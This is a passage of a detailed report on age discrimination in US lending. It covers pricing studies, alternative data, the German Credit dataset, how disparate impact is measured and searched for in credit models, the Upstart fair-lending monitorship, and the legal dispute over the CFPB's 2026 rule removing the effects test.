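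Amornsiripanitch notes that none of this shows whether any particular lender used age, and that only a review of that lender's own files could.

### What older borrowers pay

Older people who get a mortgage also pay slightly more for it. In the 2023 study, borrowers aged 70 and over paid an interest rate about 0.10 percentage points higher than borrowers in their thirties on home purchase loans, and 0.04 points higher on refinances. On a $250,000 loan, an extra 0.10 points costs $250 in the first year.

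Risk is a less convincing explanation here than it is for rejections. Lenders sold the loans in this part of the study to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. These companies charge the lender fees from a published grid, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender that sells the loan passes on most of the default risk, so it has little reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same cell of the grid. This reasoning is weaker if the lender was unsure it could sell the loan.

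In the newer version, Amornsiripanitch adds a direct check using the subset of loans with data on whether the borrower later fell behind, defaulted or repaid early. Adjusting for these outcomes did not reduce the difference in interest rates between the oldest and youngest borrowers.

Older borrowers may shop around less. In a national survey of people with new mortgages, those aged 70 and over were 13 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to have checked elsewhere that their terms were reasonable. According to the published paper, shopping around too little explains part of the difference in price.

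Average prices cannot be used to tell whether older borrowers pay more only because they accept the first offer, or because lenders raise their offers to older people, expecting them not to compare prices. In the first case, the gap would appear even if a lender quoted everyone the same rates. In the second, the lender would be treating older people differently because of their age.

### Small loans and the choice of target

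Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British company that made small, high-interest loans. Employees decided which applicants got loans, and some employees were stricter than others. Because the company assigned applications to them more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how profitable the borderline applicants in each group were.

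Loans to borderline older applicants earned the company more in the long run than loans to borderline younger ones, which suggests that employees had been too strict with older applicants. The difference disappeared in the short-term results that the company used to judge its staff. Employees were disadvantaging older applicants by doing what the company rewarded.

A model can go wrong in the same way. If Larkfield trained one to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind, it might lead Larkfield to reject older people who would pay late but eventually repay in full. Leaving age out of the model would not help, because the problem is the outcome Larkfield chose to predict.

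### Bank transactions and digital traces

Some lenders now use more than credit records. In open banking, a customer lets a lender see her bank transactions. Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, studied 180 million transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied to a British lender for loans of roughly £500 to £1,000.

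Kim and colleagues tested whether spending and money management patterns could reveal personal traits left out of the model. They tried to predict sex, disability, caring for someone, and having children, and report very high accuracy for all four. They also grouped customers by financial behavior alone and found that the groups differed in several of these traits at once.

The lender had recorded applicants' ages in ten bands, but age is not among the four traits. The accuracy for disability, caring and children may be overstated, because the researchers identified those traits from the same bank transactions. About three-quarters of the applicants were women, and the lender served mainly public sector workers. The study is better evidence that bank data can contain hidden personal information than it is of how much using that data would change lending to older people.

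Bank account data very likely reveal age. For example, a monthly Social Security payment would often show that an American account holder is retired.

Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, examined about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay later. Details that any website can collect, such as the customer's device, email provider and the time of day, predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score did, and the two together did better still.

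About 0.9% of customers defaulted overall, but the rate was 2.1% among those who ordered by mobile phone and 0.7% among those who used a desktop computer. Younger people may have been more likely to order by phone, in which case the device would carry some information about age. The model's overall accuracy does not measure how much of its predictive power came from that information. Larkfield would have to add age to the model and see how much predictive power the device still had, as it did with its own email feature.

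### The German Credit dataset

Moldovan (2022) noted in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* that real lending data are scarce, and released a set of Romanian consumer loans partly for that reason. Lacking better data, computer scientists have used a small dataset called German Credit to test many methods for making models fairer. It describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975.

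Researchers usually divide the borrowers at age 25 and treat the younger group as disadvantaged. Of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, 58% have the label "good", compared with 73% of the 810 older borrowers. Papers often describe this 15-percentage-point gap as bias in lending, and measure a method's success by how much it reduces the corresponding gap in a model's predictions.

Everyone in the file got a loan, and the labels record whether they kept to their contracts. The gap therefore shows that younger customers repaid less reliably, as they did at Montgomery Ward in the same decade, but not that the bank treated them unfairly. The default rates are also unrealistic, because whoever assembled the file included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had.

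The German Credit dataset is also poorly suited to testing compliance with US law, which lets a statistically sound scoring system count youth against a borrower but not old age. Dividing borrowers at 25 puts a 67-year-old in the same group as a 30-year-old. A method could therefore close the gap between the two groups while lowering the scores of older borrowers, whom ECOA protects most.

### Language models that make loan decisions

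A language model can read an application as ordinary text, including the applicant's age, so a tester can easily change only the age and see whether the answer changes. A lender can't run this test on its staff's past decisions, since no two real applicants are identical.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell, Lovitt and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, run at the AI company Anthropic on its own model, Claude 2.0. The researchers wrote 70 hypothetical decisions, including whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's sex, race and age, with ages from 20 to 100 in steps of ten. For each version, they measured how likely the model was to answer yes.

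The model tended to favor women and non-white people over white men whose details were otherwise the same. But it was less likely to decide in favor of people over 60 than in favor of younger people. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, considerably reduced these differences.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has replaced Claude 2.0 many times since 2023, and newer models may behave quite differently. The main findings combine all 70 decisions, most of which had nothing to do with credit, and the researchers had no repayment records to compare the decisions with.

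The method is still useful because a lender can repeat it on any model it plans to use. Suppose Larkfield submitted the same application twice, changing only the applicant's age from 58 to 67, and the model approved only the application with the age 58. A general-purpose language model would probably count as a judgmental system, so Larkfield would need a reason specific to that application, such as income that will stop before the loan ends. Without one, it would have good evidence that the model was treating older applicants less favorably because of their age.

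A model that passes could still discriminate in practice, because it may infer an applicant's age from other details, such as the year she finished high school.

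## Disparate impact: how an unequal effect by age is measured and justified

Until July 2026, comment 6(a)-2 to Regulation B stated that a lending practice could be discriminatory even if nobody intended it and age played no part in it. The comment called this doctrine the effects test and traced it to employment cases under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Federal Reserve wrote the comment, and the CFPB kept it when it took over the regulation. The CFPB removed it in a 2026 rule on the ground that ECOA does not authorize the doctrine, which the rule's opponents dispute in court. The methods that lenders developed under the old comment are still the most established way to measure a model's effect on older applicants.

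### The three steps

Under the old comment, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need. Even then, it could be illegal if that need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". Courts usually divide the doctrine into three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice, such as a scoring model, has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
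2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it can't, it loses.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller effect.

The comment gave the example of a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. The requirement might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others. It would probably still be lawful if the lender could show that income is related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. The same reasoning would apply to retired people. A lender could justify a minimum income of $20,000 for a $1,000 overdraft line more easily than a minimum of $60,000.

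Regulators have disagreed about who must prove the third step, which concerns whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Federal Reserve Board proposed a comment in December 1994 under which a scoring system with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it was a business necessity "with no less discriminatory alternative available". Commenters objected to the standard of proof, and the Board dropped the proposal six months later. The federal regulator of credit unions told lenders in 1995 that they would have to prove there was no such alternative, but the examination procedures that several agencies later shared put the burden on the applicant.

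The burden of proof matters because an applicant can't easily find a better model without the lender's data, and she needs a statistical expert to prove the unequal effect. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had successfully challenged a credit score for disparate impact.

### A worked case

Suppose Larkfield trains a new model that does not use age. It receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them from people aged 62 or over, and approves 60% of the younger applicants and 45% of the older ones. Lenders commonly express such a gap as an adverse impact ratio:

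ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

A common benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80, which comes from federal guidelines on hiring tests and does not appear in ECOA. The law firm Relman Colfax used a stricter limit of 0.90 in its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). The firm reasoned that a lender can adjust and recheck an automated model more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. Larkfield's ratio is below both limits.

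The gap must also be too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points is about 12 standard errors, far above the usual threshold of two. At a credit union with 100 applicants and the same approval rates, the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors.

The ratio of approval rates can make a gap look small when a lender approves nearly everyone. If a mortgage lender approved 96% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones, the ratio would be 0.94 and pass both limits, even though the lender refused older applicants two and a half times as often.

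Larkfield's 15-point gap is not adjusted for income or credit history, unlike the gaps in the Philadelphia mortgage study. That study compared similar applicants, which helps to detect unequal treatment. A disparate-impact claim challenges the lender's criteria, so adjusting for them could hide the effect they cause. The lender can defend the criteria at the second step of the test, and Larkfield would probably succeed because its model predicts default.

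Larkfield then finds an alternative model that approves 59% of younger applicants and 52% of older ones. This raises the ratio to 0.88 but lowers the model's AUC (area under the curve) from 0.740 to 0.737. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repaid a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The alternative therefore ranks three fewer pairs correctly out of every 1,000.

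Whether Larkfield had to switch under the old comment depends on what "reasonably" and "as well" mean. If an alternative must be at least as accurate, Larkfield could keep its model. But many lenders are less strict. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three recurring thresholds. A lender may accept an alternative that is within one or two percentage points of the original model, is within the original's margin of error, or still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. Larkfield's alternative loses 0.3 points, so it easily meets the first threshold.

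Larkfield's usual practice could also count against it. If it normally lets a model's AUC fall by 0.02 before rebuilding it, it would struggle to argue that a loss of 0.003 is unacceptable. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35 interviews. One participant complained of this inconsistency, and another said they had met modelers who considered a change of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful.

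The change's effect on profit depends on the default rate among approved borrowers, which the AUC does not measure. The original model approves 5,700 people and the alternative approves 5,760. As before, Larkfield earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. If 5.0% of borrowers default under the original model, Larkfield makes about $1,539,000. Under the alternative, it makes about $22,000 (1.4%) less if 5.1% default, but about $16,000 more if the rate stays at 5.0%, because it lends to more people.

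The law on such costs is unsettled. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that a lender must switch if the two models cost it about the same. In actions against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified less discriminatory pricing policies that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. But a lawyer who spoke to Black, Bogen and colleagues did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions. A court applying the old comment would probably have expected Larkfield to accept a loss of 1.4% or explain why it couldn't.

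### Which ages to compare

Comparing people aged 62 and over with everyone younger can hide what happens to the young. Suppose Larkfield divides the same applicants into three groups:

| Age | Applicants | Approved by the original model | Approved by the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 48% | 41% |
| 30 to 61 | 6,000 | 64% | 65% |
| 62 and over | 2,000 | 45% | 52% |

The alternative approves 140 more applicants aged 62 or over and 140 fewer applicants under 30. The overall approval rate for applicants under 62 barely changes because the group aged 30 to 61 is so large. But the ratio of the approval rate for applicants under 30 to the rate for those aged 30 to 61 falls from 0.75 to 0.63.

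Relman Colfax tested for age disparities only between applicants aged 62 or older and those under 62, because Regulation B defines elderly applicants as 62 or older and a central purpose of the ban is to protect older people. It would not recommend an alternative that significantly worsened an already large gap for another protected group. Larkfield's alternative would meet that condition if Larkfield tested only at 62, but fail it if people under 30 were treated as a separate group. Larkfield would then have to look for a third model.

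ECOA protects a 24-year-old from age discrimination, but a disparate-impact claim on her behalf would be weaker than one for a 67-year-old. A statistically sound scoring system may openly deduct points for being 24 if the data support it, so it would be odd to forbid a lender using such a system from scoring a short credit history with the same effect. This argument doesn't help a lender with a judgmental system, which is not allowed to score age at all, or excuse a penalty for youth that the data don't support.

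Treating all applicants aged 62 and over as one group can also hide differences within it. If half of Larkfield's older applicants were 70 or over, an overall approval rate of 45% could combine a rate of 55% for those aged 62 to 69 with 35% for those 70 and over. Larkfield should choose its age groups before it looks at the results. If it tries every possible dividing line, it will probably find a large gap at one of them by chance, and a lender that wants to find no disparity can choose the line with the smallest gap.

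### Why age is easier to test than race

Lenders usually know their applicants' dates of birth, so they can calculate approval rates by age directly. Except in mortgage lending, they generally don't know applicants' race and must estimate it.

When Relman Colfax tested Upstart's lending, it took age from the date of birth on each application but had to estimate sex and race. It estimated sex from first names, using Social Security records and classifying a person only if the name was at least 80% likely to belong to one sex. It estimated race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The firm did not test the results for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

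Lenders seem to test their credit models less for age than for race and sex, even though they have better data on age. An engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that firms mostly tested for race and sex, and were "not very interested" in working out how to test for other traits because regulators seemed satisfied.

Fear of regulators also explains much of the testing that lenders do. People at several firms told the researchers they worried more about government examinations than about private lawsuits, and one said the company wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. The 2026 rule weakens that incentive, although states can still demand tests, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest.

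### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory model with the same accuracy almost always exists. They rely on model multiplicity, the fact that different models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose two models each misjudge 200 of 1,000 past borrowers. One might refuse 60 older people who would have repaid, while the other refuses 30 such people and makes more of its mistakes elsewhere. A lender that compares only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

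One proposal is to make the lender, rather than the applicant, search for a less discriminatory model. Lenders already build and compare many versions of a model, so they could record the gap between groups for each version along with its accuracy. At the second step of a disparate impact case, where the lender justifies its model, it would also have to prove that it had made a reasonable search. The main objection is that the lender might have to prove a negative, that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The Department of Housing and Urban Development gave that reason for making plaintiffs identify an alternative in housing discrimination cases.

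The most common search method in the interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues was drop-one analysis. In this simple method, the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, checks the results, then restores the feature and tries the next. This can miss features that stand in for each other, such as length of credit history and years at the same address. Larkfield might have to remove or limit both. A model with 30 features needs only 30 drop-one tests, but testing every combination of features would take more than a billion.

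A few firms build thousands of models and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model within the lender's performance limits or certifies that no such linear model exists.

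Without such a certificate, a lender could search forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that the lender should stop when training another model is unlikely to reduce the gap enough to be worthwhile. If Larkfield generates models at random, for example, the hundredth has only a 1% chance of being the fairest so far. A smarter search might do better, so the rule shows only that continuing with the same method is unlikely to be worthwhile.

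The model that ranks as the fairest of a thousand may do so by chance. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that a purely numerical definition of such an algorithm is problematic when there is no new data on which to compare the models. They conclude that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

An applicant who sues faces a harder search for a fairer model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) reports that straightforward methods require the lender's trained model or a large part of its training data. The paper describes the search using a frontier, the set of models that nobody can make fairer without losing accuracy. If Larkfield's model is already on the frontier, no equally accurate model will be fairer, and the dispute becomes how much accuracy the lender must give up. In Relman Colfax's experience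 this is common, because lenders have already tuned their models for accuracy.

### The Upstart monitorship

The dispute over accuracy was the main obstacle in the most detailed public test of a US lending model. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it signed an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) to let Relman Colfax test its model.

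Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that, on average, they were equal between colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group and all other colleges.

The monitor tested for an effect by age but did not report results for young adults. In the first quarter of 2021, Upstart's model approved applicants aged 62 or over at a higher rate than younger applicants and offered them better prices. It approved women slightly less often than men. Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90, so the monitor searched for models that would narrow the gap between Black and white applicants.

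The monitor, Relman Colfax, also looked for proxies for age, as its third report (2022) describes. Together, Upstart's features were good at identifying who was 62 or over. The monitor measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of a group without including many outsiders. Guessing scored 0.062, and a model with Upstart's features scored 0.557. The most revealing features included the graduation year of an applicant's most recent degree.

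To find out whether these features predicted risk only because they revealed age, the monitor retrained the model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers. Removing the features still made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for being 62 or over. But the test can't rule out that the features were proxies for age in general, because a graduation year could still help the model distinguish a 25-year-old from a 55-year-old in the under-62 group.

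Upstart already capped some features that measure time, so that values above the cap, which mostly belong to older people, all counted the same. It later adopted the monitor's advice to set lower caps on certain nontraditional features.

The search for a fairer model tried many combinations of features and settings. The monitor focused on two of the results, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
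|---|---|---|
| Increase in the error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in the number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and under Model 4 every tested group had a ratio of at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts each loan correctly, which the monitor knew was false. They also leave out applicants Upstart would have rejected who would have repaid.

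The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor instead asked Upstart to use the same method for future versions. Upstart agreed to most of this request, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90, but they could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose.

The monitor calculated that the average error of Upstart's model could easily be 10 points higher or lower on another sample of borrowers. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor would accept any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart instead ran its model and the alternative on the same borrowers and measured the difference directly.

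Larkfield's models illustrate why the two methods disagree. Suppose Larkfield tests them on 5,000 loans, of which 400 defaulted. The standard error of the original model's AUC is about 0.015, so any alternative with an AUC above about 0.725 would pass under the monitor's method, and the model at 0.737 passes easily. But a sample of borrowers who are hard to rank lowers both models' AUCs, so the difference between the AUCs varies much less than either one does. If the alternative is worse by about 0.003 in sample after sample, that would count as a real loss under Upstart's method.

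Upstart has the better argument about which model is more accurate. The monitor's allowance also depends on the amount of test data. With ten times as many loans, Larkfield's allowance would shrink from 0.015 to about 0.005, even though the same loss of accuracy would cost Larkfield just as much per loan. In Upstart's case, the allowance fell from 10 points to about 5 when the monitor used 15 test samples instead of 5.

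The monitor's underlying point was that a real difference in performance can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, it trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was cautious about this result because it had used later data to choose which features to remove. It also found that Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's existing model. Upstart replied that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy and also care about early repayment, which Upstart's error measure includes.

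Setting a dollar limit before the search would address the dispute more directly than either method. The company could decide how much profit it can give up, then accept any fairer model that costs less than that. The number of borrowers in the test sample would then not affect whether a 3.6% loss is acceptable.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. In its final report, the monitor, Relman Colfax (2024), warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the original exactly, and that elaborate testing may then become "window-dressing". Upstart offered its own method, which it said could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not verify this.

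### Adjusting a model to help a group

Choosing a model because it approves more people from one group may itself look like disparate treatment. Many lenders take this risk seriously, and Black, Bogen and colleagues found that some keep the people who build a model away from the people who test it for discrimination. An engineer at one firm described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another firm lets its modelers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because after 150 runs they could in effect work out applicants' race.

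The objection is strongest against a lender that sets different cutoffs by race, since two applicants with the same score could get different decisions. It is weaker against a lender that compares models, each of which scores everyone by the same formula. Even so, a lender that picks a model because it helps Black applicants is acting "because of" race, in the words of *Feeney*. The 2026 rule may increase the risk, because its comment on proxies covers features designed to give a group an advantage as well as those designed to harm it.

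For applicants aged 62 or over, the objection largely fails. Any lender may favor them because of their age, so Larkfield may use dates of birth in its search and choose the model most favorable to them. It could also keep the original model and lower the cutoff for older applicants until it approved 52% of them, which would add 140 approvals. If those additional borrowers had average repayment odds of 8 to 1, Larkfield would expect to lose about $133 on each loan, or $18,700 in total. That is less than the $22,000 that the alternative model might cost, and Larkfield would not have to refuse any more applicants under 30.

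Larkfield could not lower the cutoff for people under 30 without a special purpose credit program. It could still look for a model that happened to approve more young people. But if it chose a model for that reason, a 45-year-old it refused could make the same objection that a white applicant might make to a search based on race.

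## Does the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibit disparate impact?

Larkfield's new model approved 60% of applicants under 62 and 45% of those 62 or older. If ECOA covers disparate impact, Larkfield must justify that gap and may have to switch to a model that narrows it. If ECOA covers only disparate treatment, the gap does not violate the Act by itself, although an applicant could still use it as evidence that Larkfield meant to exclude older people.

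For almost fifty years, federal agencies interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting disparate impact, but the CFPB took the opposite view in its 2026 rule. The Act never mentions disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers it.

### What the 2026 rule changed

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB reviewed Regulation B in light of the order and proposed changes to it that November. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The table shows what the rule changed on disparate impact.

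| Provision | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| § 1002.6(a), the general rule on using information | The legislative history indicates that Congress intended an "effects test" | The Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" |
| Comment 6(a)-2, on neutral practices | A neutral practice may be illegal because of its effect, unless it meets a business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well | The Act does not prohibit neutral practices, apart from deliberate proxies |
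| Comment 2(p)-4, on scoring systems | An applicant could challenge neutral factors in a credit score under the effects test | The CFPB deleted this sentence |

One industry commenter wanted the CFPB to delete the old sentence in § 1002.6(a) without replacing it, because courts decide what a statute means. The CFPB agreed that courts make the final decision, but it added the new sentence anyway because Regulation B had contained the opposite interpretation.

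Opponents of the rule warned that intent is hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision, while the CFPB worried that the effects test would burden AI developers. Neither concern was decisive: the agency wrote that "policy cannot override the law", so the rule's validity depends mainly on what Congress enacted.

### The Supreme Court's test

The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whether or not the company had meant to discriminate.

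The Court said little in *Griggs* about the wording of that law. In later cases it has paid much closer attention to wording, and the most useful of these for ECOA concerns age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave proportionally larger raises to officers with less than five years of service. They sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which has two main clauses:

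- An employer may not refuse to hire a person, or otherwise discriminate against them, because of age.
- An employer may not deprive a person of job opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" because of age.

Four justices concluded that the second clause covers unintended effects because it describes what happens to the employee. Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote by deferring to the agency that enforces the law. But the four thought the first clause covers only disparate treatment because it describes what the employer does, and the justices who rejected their reading of the second clause agreed with them about the first. The officers still lost because the city had a reasonable explanation for its plan.

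ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of age. The CFPB considers this a plain ban on discrimination, like the first clause in *Smith*, and finds nothing in ECOA like the second clause to extend it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, makes the same comparison in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion it wrote in June at the FTC's request.

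The comparison is strong because both laws deal with age. Congress passed the employment law in 1967, so the drafters of ECOA could have copied its second clause, but they had little reason to think it mattered. When Congress banned age discrimination in lending in 1976, *Griggs* was the leading case on unintended effects, and the Court had not explained there which words of the statute at issue covered them. The CFPB criticizes *Griggs* for containing "virtually no analysis" of the statute's text. That criticism also helps the agency's opponents, because a legislator who had read *Griggs* could reasonably have believed that a ban on discrimination was enough to cover unintended effects.

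Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the intent behind it, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court found such a reference in section 804(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or certain other traits.

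### "On the basis of"

The rule's opponents argue that ECOA does refer to consequences, because it bans discrimination "on the basis of" age and other traits. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers with a discriminatory effect. Congress passed ECOA three years after that decision.

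The CFPB answers that the justices in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. The 1964 law also already contained the words "otherwise adversely affect", so it is hard to show that its reach came from a phrase the Court used to describe it.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the phrase "on the basis of" excludes disparate impact. In its view, to discriminate against someone normally means to notice a difference and act on it, so a lender cannot discriminate "on the basis of" a trait that played no part in its decision. This may be the more natural reading. But as the office acknowledges, the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the similar phrase "because of" does not rule out disparate-impact claims. The phrase therefore does not settle the question for either side.

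A consumer group based another argument on a difference in ECOA's wording. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" age, but "because" an applicant's income comes from public assistance. If only the first phrase covers effects, a 67-year-old could challenge the effect of Larkfield's income bands on older people but not their effect on people who receive Social Security. The CFPB thinks Congress changed the phrase for grammatical reasons, which is more plausible because "on the basis of all or part of the applicant's income derives" is ungrammatical.

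Commenters also pointed to the Americans with Disabilities Act, which uses "on the basis of" and covers disparate impact in employment. But Congress made that coverage explicit by including standards that "have the effect of discrimination". ECOA has no such language, so the comparison favors the CFPB.

### A lending ban without words about effects

Those who read ECOA to prohibit disparate impact have a much better argument in section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act. That section forbids businesses that deal in home sales and mortgages to "discriminate against any person" in making a transaction available, or in its terms, because of race and other traits. It reads much like ECOA and contains nothing like "otherwise adversely affect", yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the section covers disparate impact.

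The Court explained this only briefly, saying that it had interpreted similar language the same way in *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979). That case concerned federal money for schools that were desegregating. A school district was ineligible if it had a practice that "results in the disproportionate demotion or dismissal" of minority staff, or if it "otherwise engaged in discrimination" in hiring, promoting or assigning employees. The first part plainly covers effects. The Court decided that the second does too, because the two were so closely connected.

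The CFPB infers that a plain ban on discrimination can cover disparate impact only if a nearby provision does. Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act is a plain ban, and two provisions near it might cover disparate impact. Section 804(a) contains the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Section 805(c) lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, which they would not need permission to do if the law covered only disparate treatment. ECOA has no provision of either kind.

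This explanation fits *Harris* well, as well as the Court's remark in *Inclusive Communities* that the words "otherwise make unavailable" were of "central importance". But it is the CFPB's reconstruction, and the Court did not say that section 805(a) depends on section 804(a). They are separate sections about different kinds of business, whereas the clauses in *Harris* were parts of one sentence. Congress also added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote section 805, as the CFPB notes, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

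A judge who took the holding on section 805(a) at face value could reason that if this ban on discrimination in mortgage lending covers effects, so does the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's similarly worded ban on discrimination in all lending. The CFPB warns that if the word "discriminate" were sufficient, almost every antidiscrimination law would cover disparate impact, and the Court would not have needed to examine them one by one. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), for example, the Court treated the ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programs as covering only intentional discrimination.

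### What the exceptions for age imply

In both *Smith* and *Inclusive Communities*, the justices also considered the statutes' exceptions, reasoning that Congress would not write an exception for conduct it had not prohibited. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer act on "reasonable factors other than age". An employer that acts on a factor other than age has usually not committed disparate treatment, so the exception would have little effect unless the law also prohibited disparate impact.

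ECOA's exceptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that involves age directly. One lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age. Without that exception, it would be disparate treatment for Larkfield to deduct points from a 22-year-old because she is 22. The other exceptions let a lender ask about age for certain purposes or favor applicants aged 62 or over. The CFPB concludes that nothing in the list suggests that Congress expected disparate-impact claims.

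The Act's exception for scoring age doesn't settle whether the Act prohibits disparate impact. A law that banned both disparate treatment and disparate impact would need the same exception, or no lender could score age at all. The Office of Legal Counsel also suggests that Congress would have written exceptions for neutral factors if it had expected disparate-impact claims. However, disparate-impact doctrine already lets a lender justify a neutral practice by showing a business need, so Congress may have seen no reason to add exceptions.

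One opponent argued that the Act's exceptions imply liability for effects. The Act lets a lender ask an applicant's age only for specified purposes, and the commenter saw no reason to restrict harmless questions unless their effects might be illegal. The CFPB replied that asking a person's age is not neutral, because a lender that asks without a permitted reason gives the applicant direct evidence that it may have considered age.

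The exception for scoring age also contains the rule that protects applicants aged 62 or over. The Office of Legal Counsel summarizes the exception as allowing a system to consider age if it does not "explicitly" assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, but the word "explicitly" does not appear in the Act. The word would matter for a machine learning model that has age as an input but no table of points. If such a model learned to give some 67-year-olds lower scores than otherwise identical 58-year-olds, the lender could argue that it had not explicitly assigned a negative value to their age. The Act's wording does not support that argument. The lender would also be using age itself, so the case would not depend on disparate impact.

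### Punitive damages

When a court sets punitive damages under ECOA, it must consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Opponents of the rule infer that violations can be unintentional. According to one commenter, some House members objected during the debate over this language that limiting punitive damages to intentional violations would rule out such damages in disparate-impact cases, so those members evidently thought ECOA allowed such cases.

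The CFPB replies that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as the difference between acting on purpose and recklessly disregarding the law. A simpler answer is that lenders can violate ECOA unintentionally without discriminating. For example, Larkfield could miss the thirty-day deadline for notifying applicants because of a clerical error. The clause could refer to such errors even if every discrimination claim required intent, so it makes sense without disparate impact. The House members' remarks are better evidence than the clause, but they show only what a few legislators believed.

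### The committee reports of 1976

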